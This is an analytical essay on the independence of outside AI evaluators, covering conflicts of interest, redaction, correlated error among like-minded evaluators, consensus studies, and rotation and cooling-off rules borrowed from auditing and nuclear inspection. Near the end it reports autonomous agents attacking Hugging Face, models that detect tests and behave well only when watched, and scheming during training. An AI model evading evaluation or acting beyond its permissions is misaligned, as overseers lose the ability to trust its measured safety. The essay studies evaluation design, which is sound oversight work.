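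The open letter says companies should not retaliate against evaluators by suing them or punishing them for unflattering conclusions, and that evaluators should have funding they can count on even if a company objects. The letter had more than 100 signatories when the forum published it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Transluce later put the number above 200. Several signatories lead evaluation groups that would gain work if companies followed the letter's advice. This is a conflict of interest by the same standard the letter applies to others, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

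### The dispute over publication

Outsiders can check an evaluation for bias only if the evaluator has the right to publish. The open letter would let companies remove information only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's looser terms let it redact any non-public information from METR's November study.

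Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. In November it said it aimed to avoid speeding up other developers. That may be a good safety reason if faster competitors would make a dangerous race worse, but it also protects Anthropic's business. An outsider can't separate the two motives without seeing the redacted text.

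METR's earlier risk report on four companies, including Anthropic, was less heavily redacted. It says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it notes. The later study looked much more closely at how one company does its research, which may explain most of the difference. If so, deeper access produces better-informed findings that outsiders are less able to check, and embedded evaluators will face this problem repeatedly.

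Anthropic gives METR more access and broader publication rights than it gives its other evaluators. If publication rights differ, the public record will mostly contain the work of the evaluator that negotiated best. When an evaluator publishes less, readers can't tell whether it found nothing, found something it couldn't disclose, or had a smaller task. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's whole approach will create meaningful oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

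### Have any of these ties changed a finding?

No study has yet shown whether ties like these changed a finding about a frontier model. Critics have documented many of these ties, as have the evaluators who hold them, but nobody has compared the conclusions of evaluators with and without such ties on the same evidence.

METR's record offers some evidence against the simplest accusation, that it tells Anthropic what Anthropic wants to hear. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models posed little risk of automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR objected that a survey of Anthropic staff had a small sample, and it criticized the framing and lack of detail of the questions. It also cited its own earlier research, which had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. In November, METR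 disputed whether Anthropic's models had still been below the company's early-warning threshold.

Five months after METR's critical May review, Anthropic gave METR more access than any outside evaluator had previously had there. This is evidence against the fear of retaliation, but it is only one case. Anthropic also benefited from METR's criticism, since an evaluator that sometimes disagrees is more convincing when it agrees. In November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, which was the question that mattered most to the company. A mildly biased evaluator could produce the same record by making real criticisms of the argument while slightly underestimating the overall risk.

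People in AI safety disagree about how much to infer from the ties alone. Defenders of the evaluators point out that financial regulators also recruit from the industry they supervise, because that is where people learn how it works. They want critics to identify bad decisions, not just suspicious friendships. Critics answer that outsiders can't see most decisions, so they have to use whatever evidence is available. They argue that a tie doesn't prove bias but does make it more likely.

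The critics are right that a tie is evidence, but a current job negotiation with the company under assessment is much stronger evidence than a contract that ended years ago. The defenders' request for examples is harder to meet when a company has redacted the evidence behind a decision, so heavier redaction should bring stricter conflict rules. Disclosure alone may be enough for an evaluator whose data anyone can download, but evaluators have a stronger duty to step aside when their most important evidence must stay secret.

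Bak-Coleman's remaining argument is about trust and doesn't require showing that any finding was biased. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded charities that created the groups inspecting those companies, with staff moving between all of them. Most people would probably want better evidence of independence than a completed checklist. METR's own test is also based on what a reasonable outsider would think, not on whether the evaluator was in fact fair.

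## Do evaluators share assumptions, and what do they miss?

Evaluators with similar training, methods or beliefs tend to make the same mistakes without noticing them. This is called correlated error. It can affect honest evaluators who have no shares, friends or job prospects at a developer, so conflict-of-interest rules do little about it. People who think a field has become too uniform sometimes call it a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

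Many evaluators came through the same few fellowships, so it is reasonable to worry that they miss the same things. They may hold the same mistaken beliefs about which risks matter, rely on the same faulty tools, or see the same small part of the evidence. Recruiting people with different beliefs would help only if the beliefs are at fault. It would not fix the tools or give evaluators access to evidence that a developer withholds from all of them.

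### Who decides which risks to test for?

In September 2026, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote that a badly built system of outside assessment could neglect the most consequential ways AI causes harm, as well as the harms that affect people most. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The center, which works on civil rights and technology, is itself a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

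In that example, even skilled and honest auditors could do everything the law required and still miss what was important. Evaluators of frontier models mostly choose for themselves what to examine, but they could also miss something important if they all chose the same things.

Abdu and Jacobs, writing in a Yale law journal, argue that AI evaluation has always involved politics and that recent events in the United States have made this visible. They cite the federal executive order on "woke AI" and the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for technical standards that promote national security, free speech and "American values". If a new government can change what evaluators are supposed to look for, the earlier priorities were somebody's choice too. Some priorities can still be better than others, but evaluators should be able to explain why they test for one harm and not another. Agreement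 within the field is a poor explanation if the field is small and selects its own members.

### The dispute over effective altruism

Critics most often trace the evaluators' priorities to effective altruism. Many people in the movement give special weight to existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Bak-Coleman argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a larger ecosystem that grew on effective altruist money, nominally aimed at such risks and at AI safety. He says that Page Hedley, for example, was at four organisations before Guidelight. He describes three of them as effective altruist charities or as funded by such charities, and the fourth is OpenAI.

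Bak-Coleman's article also opens by dismissing as "crank claims" the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity. He objects both that much of the evaluators' money comes from one movement and that the movement is wrong about the danger, but a reader could accept one objection without the other. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is plausible may be glad that donors paid for tests before governments did, and still want to know what those tests miss.

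Bak-Coleman says people involved in the forum responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1. The standard answers part of his complaint, because it covers control, money and disclosure. It doesn't cover shared beliefs, and it is hard to see how a standard of this kind could, since evaluators can't disclose assumptions they don't know they have.

In a discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone speaking for Redwood Research replied to a related worry, that evaluators depend too much on developers to risk upsetting them. They wrote that Redwood doesn't rely much on official relationships with AI companies, and that losing them would be unwelcome but wouldn't threaten its existence. This is a good answer about developers, but it leaves open the question of donors. The acknowledgements in the notes give some idea of how few people take part in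 this conversation. They include Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

A better defence of the evaluators than any of these replies is that people who worry about losing control of AI are more likely than others to take a job testing for that risk, much as people who worry about infectious disease are more likely to become epidemiologists. Evaluators may therefore have shared this concern before they entered the field, and a university or a ministry hiring for the same work might end up with many of the same people. Taking a grant also doesn't prove that a researcher shares the donor's philosophy. METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which are not effective altruist organisations.

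The defence has a limit, however. If nearly everyone who evaluates frontier models joined the field because they were worried about one kind of danger, they'll probably be good at looking for it and slower to notice others. They may also find it hard to conclude that the danger was smaller than they thought, since that would make their own work less important.

Judging by their conclusions so far, the best-known evaluators don't seem determined to find a catastrophe. METR's verdicts on Claude Mythos 5 and on Anthropic's July models were both fairly reassuring. Critics more often accuse METR of being too close to the companies. Expecting a catastrophe should make an evaluator harsher, while having a friend at the company should make her more lenient. The same person could have both biases, which might then partly cancel out, but nobody could know by how much.

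### How much do they disagree?

AI safety experts disagree with each other more than their critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with experts about how human-level AI might arrive, how it could go wrong and what people in the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a misaligned AI taking over. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and came to think the field was more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer.

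These interviews were with safety experts in general and date from May 2024 or earlier, which is a long time ago in this field. They are good evidence that some experts dissent, but there are too few of them to show how common any view is. If five of the 17 had rejected the traditional view, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such experts who reject it would run from about 10% to 56%.

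Evaluators disagree in public as well. Apollo Research and METR take opposite views on payment by developers, and Benton and Carlsmith made opposite choices about working for a developer. These disputes affect who gets hired and what gets published, but most are about how to deal with a danger that both sides take seriously. Few people in these organisations doubt the danger altogether.

Other groups are more mixed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which include METR and Transluce but also RAND, a research organisation much older than the field, and a Princeton University project that compares AI agents. The proposal for frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues lists 28 author affiliations, including Yale, the browser company Brave and the product-safety firm UL Solutions. People from such different employers probably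 have less in common than the alumni of one fellowship, so their agreement that auditors should have deep access to non-public information means more. It would mean more still if they had reached that view separately, but they drafted the proposal together and anyone who disagreed could stay out.

Government institutes have agreed on some principles too. UK AISI, which coordinates their international network in 2026, reports a consensus that evaluators should test AI systems and not only models. A system includes the model and whatever surrounds it, such as tools, instructions and safeguards. The institutes haven't settled how to test one, so they may produce quite different results even though they agree on the aim. Comparing those results would be useful.

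### A search for consensus

Evals-Consensus, an initiative that began in early 2026, tried to establish what people who evaluate AI agree on. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymised answers and reasons. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a preregistered protocol with participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice.

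The first guidance came out by June. It recommends that evaluators adopt shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations and for reporting their results, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Romero, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2026). Individuals and organisations from around the world signed a statement of support, and Romero and colleagues take the range of signatories as a sign that the guidance has backing across sectors.

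The guidance reflects agreement about how to test models well. An evaluator who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely and one who thinks the idea is absurd could both want tests to be properly documented. The guidance is therefore equally weak evidence that the field is a monoculture and that its priorities are sound.

The exercise's design also affects how much can be inferred from its consensus. Readers of the February digest could nominate themselves as participants, so the panel probably over-represented people who already cared about common standards. The experts also appear to have started from the same material, a systematic review of evaluation practices in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). The review fed into a Delphi exercise on evaluation standards, apparently this one. The reviewers warn that they may have relied too much on highly cited work and under-represented emerging or marginal perspectives.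 They assigned two people to each step and asked a wide range of experts for comments, which should have caught careless errors but would have done less to recover ideas missing from the well-known papers.

The rounds themselves make the answers more alike. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate Delphi study of 272 experts, participants rated AI risks in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and other experts' reasons, and could revise their own ratings. For questions about who was vulnerable to a risk and who was responsible for it, the researchers counted a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it.

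If all 272 experts answered such a question, 27 of them could choose the opposite end of the scale without preventing a consensus. Those 27 might be cranks, or they might be the only people in the study who worked in the affected profession. The final percentage would be the same either way, so it is useful to break the votes down by group. If auditors, developers and regulators gave the same answer in the first round, before they had seen each other's views, their agreement would be fairly good evidence. If they agreed only in the third round, some may have changed their answers because they had learned something, and others because they gave way.

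### Why agreement among similar evaluators is weak evidence

Suppose several evaluators each estimate the same quantity, such as a model's chance of completing a certain kind of cyber attack. Part of each person's error is individual, perhaps because of bad luck in the runs she observed. Another part is common to all of them, perhaps because they all learned to build the same kind of scaffolding, which doesn't bring out the model's full ability. Averaging their estimates reduces the individual part but not the common part, so additional evaluators with the same training will tend to repeat the shared error and appear to confirm it.

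A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let n be the number of evaluators, all equally accurate, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If σ² is the variance of one evaluator's error, the variance of the error in the group's average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For a group of m evaluators whose errors were unrelated, it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

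m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For five evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.6, the formula gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. The table gives other cases, including twelve evaluators, the number of organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum.

| Evaluators | Independent opinions if r = 0.2 | Independent opinions if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
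| 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Any number, however large | Below 5 | Below 1.7 |

If evaluators' errors correlate at 0.6, going from five evaluators to twenty adds the equivalent of about a tenth of an independent opinion. Two evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.2 provide as much information as an unlimited number whose errors correlate at 0.6. A law that requires three assessments of a model instead of one may add little protection if the same kind of people do all three.

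The formula also gives a reason to include outsiders. Suppose a developer has five evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.6 and wants a sixth. Another of the same kind would raise the effective number from 1.47 to 1.5. An equally accurate evaluator whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2, if the developer took a simple average. Someone from another field would probably be less accurate, at least at first. But with these figures she would still be the better choice unless her errors were typically more than about two and a half times as large as the others'.

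Nobody has measured r for evaluators of frontier models, so 0.2 and 0.6 are only illustrations. Agreement between evaluators doesn't reveal r, because they also agree when they are all correct. To measure it, a researcher would need cases where she knew the answer. She might plant 20 flaws in a copy of a monitoring system and ask two evaluators to look for them separately. If each found ten and their errors were unrelated, they would miss about five of the same flaws on average. If they missed nine of the same ones, their errors would be strongly correlated. Some of that overlap could come from flaws that are hard for anyone to find, so she would also want to give the same test to people from other backgrounds.

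Evaluators discuss the evidence with each other rather than averaging separate estimates, so a colleague who notices an error may point it out before it reaches the report. But if they have all made the same mistake, discussion mostly makes them more confident in it.

### Errors that come from shared tools

People with very different beliefs can make the same mistake if they use the same instrument. Romero and colleagues describe an example from research on the "personality" of AI models, in which some researchers gave models questionnaires designed for people and reported the resulting profiles. A later study found that 81% to 90% of these apparent personalities came from a tendency to answer in one direction whatever the question. Among people, the share is 9% to 16%. Ten research teams could have used the questionnaires and agreed with each other while mostly measuring a flaw in the test.

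Romero and colleagues report a similar problem with MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Researchers at DeepMind found 740 near-duplicates among its questions, 212 of them exact copies. A model that can answer a duplicated question gets credit for it twice. The test therefore has fewer independent questions than its total, just as a group of evaluators with correlated errors has fewer independent judgments than members.

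Using AI models to mark answers creates another risk. One benchmark in the June digest grades 22 models on how well they avoid acting like clingy companions, for instance by not pretending to have feelings. A Claude Opus model decided what counted as a violation, and Claude models came first in four of the nine categories. They may have deserved to, but a judge might also give higher marks to answers that resemble its own, and every evaluator who used that judge would then share its bias. Repeating the marking with a judge from another developer would be an easy way to check.

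Shared tools such as the AI Security Institute's Inspect framework let people repeat each other's tests, and an evaluator who wrote all her own software would make other mistakes. But a fault in how a shared framework handles a model's errors could affect many evaluations at once. Occasionally repeating tests with different software would reduce this risk without giving up the common standard.

### What gets less attention

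Tests of frontier models concentrate on catastrophic misuse, autonomous research and loss of control. AI also affects people through bias, privacy and work, and evaluators usually call these effects social impacts. Reuel and colleagues (2025) mapped who evaluates these impacts. They found that people and organisations from the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, were consistently under-represented, both among the evaluators and among those the evaluation frameworks consider.

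*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how this happens. The team searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, found over 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 of them and kept twelve projects. Three researchers independently classified every project and resolved disagreements through discussion. They asked who had authority over the evaluation's design and who controlled its infrastructure, including computing power, data, funding and access to models. They then judged how far the African participants could choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval.

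| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | 3 | None in one; not assessed in two, where no African author had a design or analysis role |
| Shared | Outsiders | 1 | Minimal |
| Africans | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| Africans | Partly Africans | 1 | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | 2 | High |
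| Africans | None needed, because nobody ran a model | 2 | Limited to criticism and analysis |

In the twelve projects studied, African researchers who designed an evaluation had at most partial independence unless they also controlled what it ran on. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical analysis.

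The same division appeared when governments tested models together. The international network of government institutes has published three joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues classified each of the ten members' roles in every exercise, producing 29 records because the United States missed the last one. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the February exercise, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for annotators, while Kenya annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili.

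By July, Kenya was also designing tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design without leading the exercise, and Kenya's is the only one of them that isn't recorded as running a model. National income doesn't fully explain this, because Canada isn't recorded as running one in any of the exercises either. The documents don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a different role.

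Kenya's tasks are good evidence that evaluators from different places think of different risks. Three of the twelve African projects tested safety in several languages, but only Kenya's tasks introduced risks defined from an African context. The usual tools also seem to work less well outside the places where they are made. In the July exercise, automated marking was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya's own tasks were marked with instruments designed elsewhere, so the people best placed to notice marking errors had the least control over the marking.

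African researchers who design their own tests can also inherit assumptions. AfroBench covers 64 African languages, more than any earlier benchmark of its kind, but adapts many of its tasks from English. A model that does badly may lack the ability, or the adapted question may make little sense. None of the twelve projects had access to an unreleased version of a model or to the internals of a proprietary one, so their findings came too late to affect a release.

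Most of these projects didn't test frontier models for catastrophic risks, and they don't show that METR or Apollo missed anything in their own work. Some of the difference is a sensible division of labour, since a team that looks for sabotage during training can't also check speech recognition in Uganda. But the two kinds of work overlap on safeguards. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that models produce more harmful content in languages with little training data, and that standard safety evaluations rarely test for the difference. Because attackers can choose which language to use, an evaluator who tries to break a safeguard only in English may overestimate how well it protects everyone, including English speakers.

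Some of these gaps have causes other than shared assumptions. In a study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for an evaluation that others designed and analysed. The evaluation ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip, so expensive hardware was not the obstacle. Adan and colleagues attribute the hospitals' exclusion to a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. If they are right, a more open-minded team in Barcelona would have produced a better study, but the hospitals still couldn't have run the next one themselves.

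### Did shared assumptions hide the Hugging Face attack?

Outside testing did not prevent OpenAI's autonomous systems from attacking Hugging Face in 2026. Apollo Research says this was because outsiders tested only final versions, which was too late. If so, an evaluator with a completely different education would also have missed the danger. Recruiting different people would be the remedy if evaluators had missed it because they all thought alike.

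Some of the evidence supports Apollo. Outsiders had considered the general danger of agents escaping a company's control, notably in METR's four-company risk report. Brundage and colleagues had also called for access to non-public information in January, and in May Apollo Research (2026) argued that outside evaluators needed deeper access, including to models' internal workings. So it is hard to argue that evaluators were content with testing finished models.

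OpenAI's own staff had far more access than any outsider, and the attack still happened, so access alone was not enough to prevent it. The staff may have shared the outsiders' assumptions, had too little time to look, or raised concerns that their managers overruled. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and the attack alone doesn't show which is right. Internal warnings from before the attack, if there were any, would be much better evidence.

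Apollo Research concedes that developers know more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. But it argues that understanding how scheming emerges, meaning how a model comes to pursue hidden aims, probably takes different skills from building models. An outside specialist organisation could gather those skills and use them at several developers. Apollo adds that this would work only if outside reviews of training became normal, rather than an arrangement with one cooperative company.

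Apollo is such an organisation and would gain work if companies took its advice. Whatever Apollo's motives, the plan also carries a risk because if one group reviewed training at every developer, a single mistaken idea about what scheming looks like would weaken every review. Two competing groups would cost more and duplicate some work, but one might notice what the other missed, particularly if their members had trained separately.

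The two explanations for the missed attack also overlap, because limited access can itself cause correlated errors. Models increasingly show what Apollo calls evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. Suppose a developer brought in twenty evaluators from twenty professions but let them test only the finished model. If the model detected the tests and behaved well, all twenty would wrongly report that it was safe. Their errors would have a correlation of nearly 1 despite their different backgrounds.

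In that situation, different evidence would help more than different people. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements provide some by giving Apollo, Transluce and METR different kinds of internal material. Although the three organisations have much in common, if they separately reached the same conclusion, that would be stronger evidence than three tests of one finished model.

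## Would rotation and cooling-off rules work with so few people?

While METR was studying Anthropic, one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. METR disclosed the talks and continued the study. Accountants, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work under stricter rules. A rotation rule limits how long the same person or firm may assess the same company. A cooling-off rule makes people wait a set time after leaving a job before they may assess their former employer or join a company they have assessed. AEF-1 has no question about recent jobs. But both kinds of rule keep qualified people from work they could do, and METR says it already can't find enough of them.

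### Rules for auditors and bank examiners

The main American rules for auditors come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 203, in the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, forbids a firm to audit a public company if the lead partner or the reviewing partner has worked on that company's audit in each of the previous five years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added a cooling-off period in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 210.2–01* (2021), which requires those two partners to stay off the client for five years. Other audit partners may serve for seven years and must then stay off for two.

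These limits apply to partners, so the firm can keep the same client for decades. Congress ordered a study of making companies change audit firms but never required it. The European Union adopted such a requirement in 2014. A listed company, bank or insurer there must generally change its audit firm after ten years, although member states can allow up to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if it appoints two firms jointly. The old firm can't return for four years.

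Section 206 of Sarbanes-Oxley sets a cooling-off period for auditors who join a client. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or chief financial officer within about a year, their former audit firm may not audit the company. The SEC's version of the rule exempts junior team members who spent ten hours or less on the audit. Senior US bank examiners face a similar one-year ban on taking a job at a bank they supervised, but the penalty falls on the examiner.

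People who move from the client to the auditor face a narrower restriction. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they may not take part in or influence an audit of any period when they worked for the client. Joe Benton left Anthropic at the end of August 2026, so a similar rule would bar him from any METR review of what Anthropic did up to then, but let him review what it did from September. The rule would have kept Tom Cunningham out of METR's four-company report only if he had still been at OpenAI during the months the report covered.

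A fixed cooling-off period suits audits of yearly accounts better than evaluations of AI models, because a company may use the same safeguard for years. Someone who designed a monitoring system in 2025 would still be judging her own work if she reviewed it in 2027. For AI, it would make more sense to bar people from assessing the models and safeguards they worked on, for as long as the company uses them.

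Auditing also has exceptions for small pools. The SEC's rotation rule exempts firms with fewer than five public-company clients and fewer than ten partners, provided that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, reviews each affected audit at least every three years. South African rules under the *Auditing Profession Act, 2005* allow a regulator to let a partner stay beyond the usual seven years if the firm has only a few auditors with the necessary knowledge.

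An AI evaluator with four developers to assess and a handful of senior staff is about the size of firm the American exemption was written for. But that exemption requires inspection in place of rotation, and nobody yet inspects AI evaluators. Exempting them from rotation without introducing inspections would leave no safeguard.

### The nuclear inspectors' shifting limit

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. They work on site full time, so they resemble embedded evaluators more closely than auditors who visit once a year do. Congress worried early on that inspectors would lose their objectivity through daily contact with a plant's staff, so the NRC limited how long they could stay. It has changed the limit five times, and *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan,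 1997) describes most of the changes.

| From | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 3 years | Keeping inspectors objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | A warning that forced moves would drive out experienced people |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced staff for other offices |
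| 1998 | 7 years, introduced gradually | Saving money on relocation |
| 2025 | 10 years | Posts still hard to fill |

*NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, recommended encouraging inspectors to move periodically without forcing them to. An inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant, so under a three-year limit she might spend up to two-thirds of her stay learning. The NRC followed the advice for four years and then went back to a fixed limit.

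Callan thought the five-year limit appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective, but his figures covered experience and turnover. In the 1994 financial year, 19 people left the programme, or 11%. In 1997, 39 left, or 22%, and 17 of them left the agency altogether. The limit was five years throughout, so it can't by itself explain why departures doubled. Most inspectors also seem to have left their plants well before the limit. If they had all stayed exactly five years, with arrivals spread evenly, their average time at a plant would have been 2.5 years. In November 1997 the NRC found averages of 1.4 years for resident inspectors and 2.1 for senior ones.

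The inspection manual that the NRC issued 15 years later still included the seven-year limit (NRC, 2013). By 2024, regional offices were also reporting exceptions to a four-year minimum stay (NRC, *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment*, 2024). A minimum stay keeps inspectors from leaving soon after they have learned a plant. Proposals for AI evaluators tend to leave it out.

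*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) says that forcing inspectors to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill and keep filled. The commission then approved the ten-year limit. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) also records its instructions to recruit from the physical sciences as well as engineering, and to let inspectors telework for up to three years at the end of a tour. If all 119 inspectors stayed to the limit, the change would reduce moves from 17 a year to about 12. It is too early to know whether it has helped. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% of full staffing in 2025, but this was better than in earlier years.

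The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a smaller body with ten resident inspectors at five sites, no longer limits the length of their tours. The NRC's *Benchmarking* says the board used to advise tours of three to five years, without strictly enforcing this, and dropped the limit in 2022 because it considered keeping the posts filled more important than any risk to objectivity. This reasoning doesn't show that long-serving inspectors stay objective.

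Much of the NRC's difficulty arises because inspectors usually have to move house when they change plants. In 1983 the commission estimated that each relocation would cost an inspector about $7,700. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an evaluator could switch between them without selling a home or taking a child out of school. AI evaluators would therefore probably be less likely than nuclear inspectors to quit because of rotation. The nuclear record is a better guide to the time they would lose learning a new site.

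The NRC also has less demanding safeguards. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Managers are to watch each inspector at work on site every year if practicable, and must record the inspector's objectivity in her annual review. The manual defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, which would cover an evaluator who left a lab in anger as well as one who still has friends there. METR could adopt most of this without hiring anyone, although a manager who shares an evaluator's background may miss things an outsider would notice.

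### Do these rules improve the work?

Accountants have argued for decades over whether companies should change audit firms or only the individual auditors. Richard Hatfield, a professor at the University of Alabama, compared the two approaches with colleagues. In Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), he said that auditors and clients did grow more familiar over time, but that changing firms brought no significant benefit beyond changing the individual auditors. He said a new partner needs two to three years to get up to speed, and a new firm perhaps a year longer. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, disagreed and thought the existing rule was inadequate.

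If Hatfield is right, a partner under the five-year limit spends about half of that time learning. AI evaluators probably learn faster. Apollo Research's first assessment at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, which would make little sense if evaluators needed two years to become useful. Developers also change their models and internal tools so often that even an evaluator who stays has to keep relearning them, which reduces the knowledge lost by replacing her.

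Research on people who leave for industry bears more directly on cooling-off periods. A 2015 study by deHaan, Kedia and colleagues examined 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. On the whole, the prospect of a private job seemed to make them pursue cases more aggressively, although lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

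Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia reached a less comforting result in 2016. They studied credit-rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated, and compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not the ratings of other companies they covered.

Kempf's 2020 study of analysts who joined investment banks helps reconcile the two. These analysts had been more accurate than colleagues rating similar products, except when they rated securities from the bank that later hired them. So the hope of a good job somewhere in the industry seems to encourage rigour, while the prospect of a job at one particular company seems to encourage favouritism towards it. The SEC's lawyers mostly moved to law firms, which want people who can fight a case, rather than to the companies they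 had sued.

AI evaluators are in a worse position than either group. A former SEC lawyer can choose among hundreds of law firms, but only a few companies build frontier models, and those are the companies evaluators assess. An evaluator who divided her time equally among four labs and then joined one of them would have spent a quarter of that time on her future employer. Redaction also weakens the reward for rigour, because other employers can't read the work and the lab that can read it has an interest in the result.

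These studies found a bias towards a specific future employer, so an evaluator should stop assessing a company once she starts talking to it about a job, and perhaps wait before joining one she has just assessed. They give less support to barring former lab employees from evaluation, because none of them tested whether people are lenient towards an employer they have already left.

### The numbers for AI

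How many evaluators such rules would exclude depends mostly on how widely the rules apply. Suppose there are 40 qualified evaluators, and 16 of them left jobs at four labs in the past two years, four from each lab, with the departures spread evenly over that period.

| Who may not assess a lab | Evaluators barred from each lab | Evaluators left for each lab |
|---|---|---|
| People who left that lab in the past year | 2 | 38 |
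| People who left that lab in the past two years | 4 | 36 |
| People who left any lab in the past year | 8 | 32 |
| People who left any lab in the past two years | 16 | 24 |

A ban on assessing one's own former employer excludes at most a tenth of the pool from assessing any one lab. Everyone can keep working, because a former Google employee, for example, can still assess the other three labs. The two-year ban covering every lab removes 40% of the pool. It would prevent someone who has just left Anthropic from assessing OpenAI, which she might judge too harshly. But if the concern is that she still owns Anthropic shares, a rule about shares would address it directly and let her colleagues without shares keep assessing.

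The averages don't show shortages of particular skills. If eight of the 40 evaluators knew how to examine a large reinforcement learning run, and six of them had recently left labs, the broad ban would leave two people to cover all four companies. This experience is hard to get outside a lab, so the ban is more likely to apply to evaluators who have it.

The same calculation works for rotation. METR has six people at Anthropic, and teams of that size at four labs would fill 24 posts. Under a three-year limit, eight of these people would have to move each year, or two per lab. The table also gives the share of each stay spent learning, assuming a newcomer needs six months. The last column assumes that evaluators spend a year away from embedded work before they go to a rival lab, so that what they know becomes less useful there.

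| Longest stay | Moves a year | Share of the stay spent learning | People needed, with a year between labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8 | 17% | 32 |
| 5 years | 4.8 | 10% | 29 |
| 7 years | 3.4 | 7% | 28 |
| 10 years | 2.4 | 5% | 27 |

Rotation alone would need no extra people, because an evaluator who left one lab could take someone else's place at another. Adding a cooling-off year between three-year stays would raise the number of people needed for 24 posts to 32. The eight people between labs at any time could still develop methods or test public models.

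The pool may be large enough for either rule alone but too small for both. The two-year ban covering every lab leaves 24 evaluators, enough to fill the 24 posts, but rotation with three-year stays and a year in between requires 32. Shortening the ban to one year leaves exactly 32, which is enough if nobody falls ill or resigns. If people are barred only from evaluating their own former employers, all 40 can serve somewhere, and eight remain for other work.

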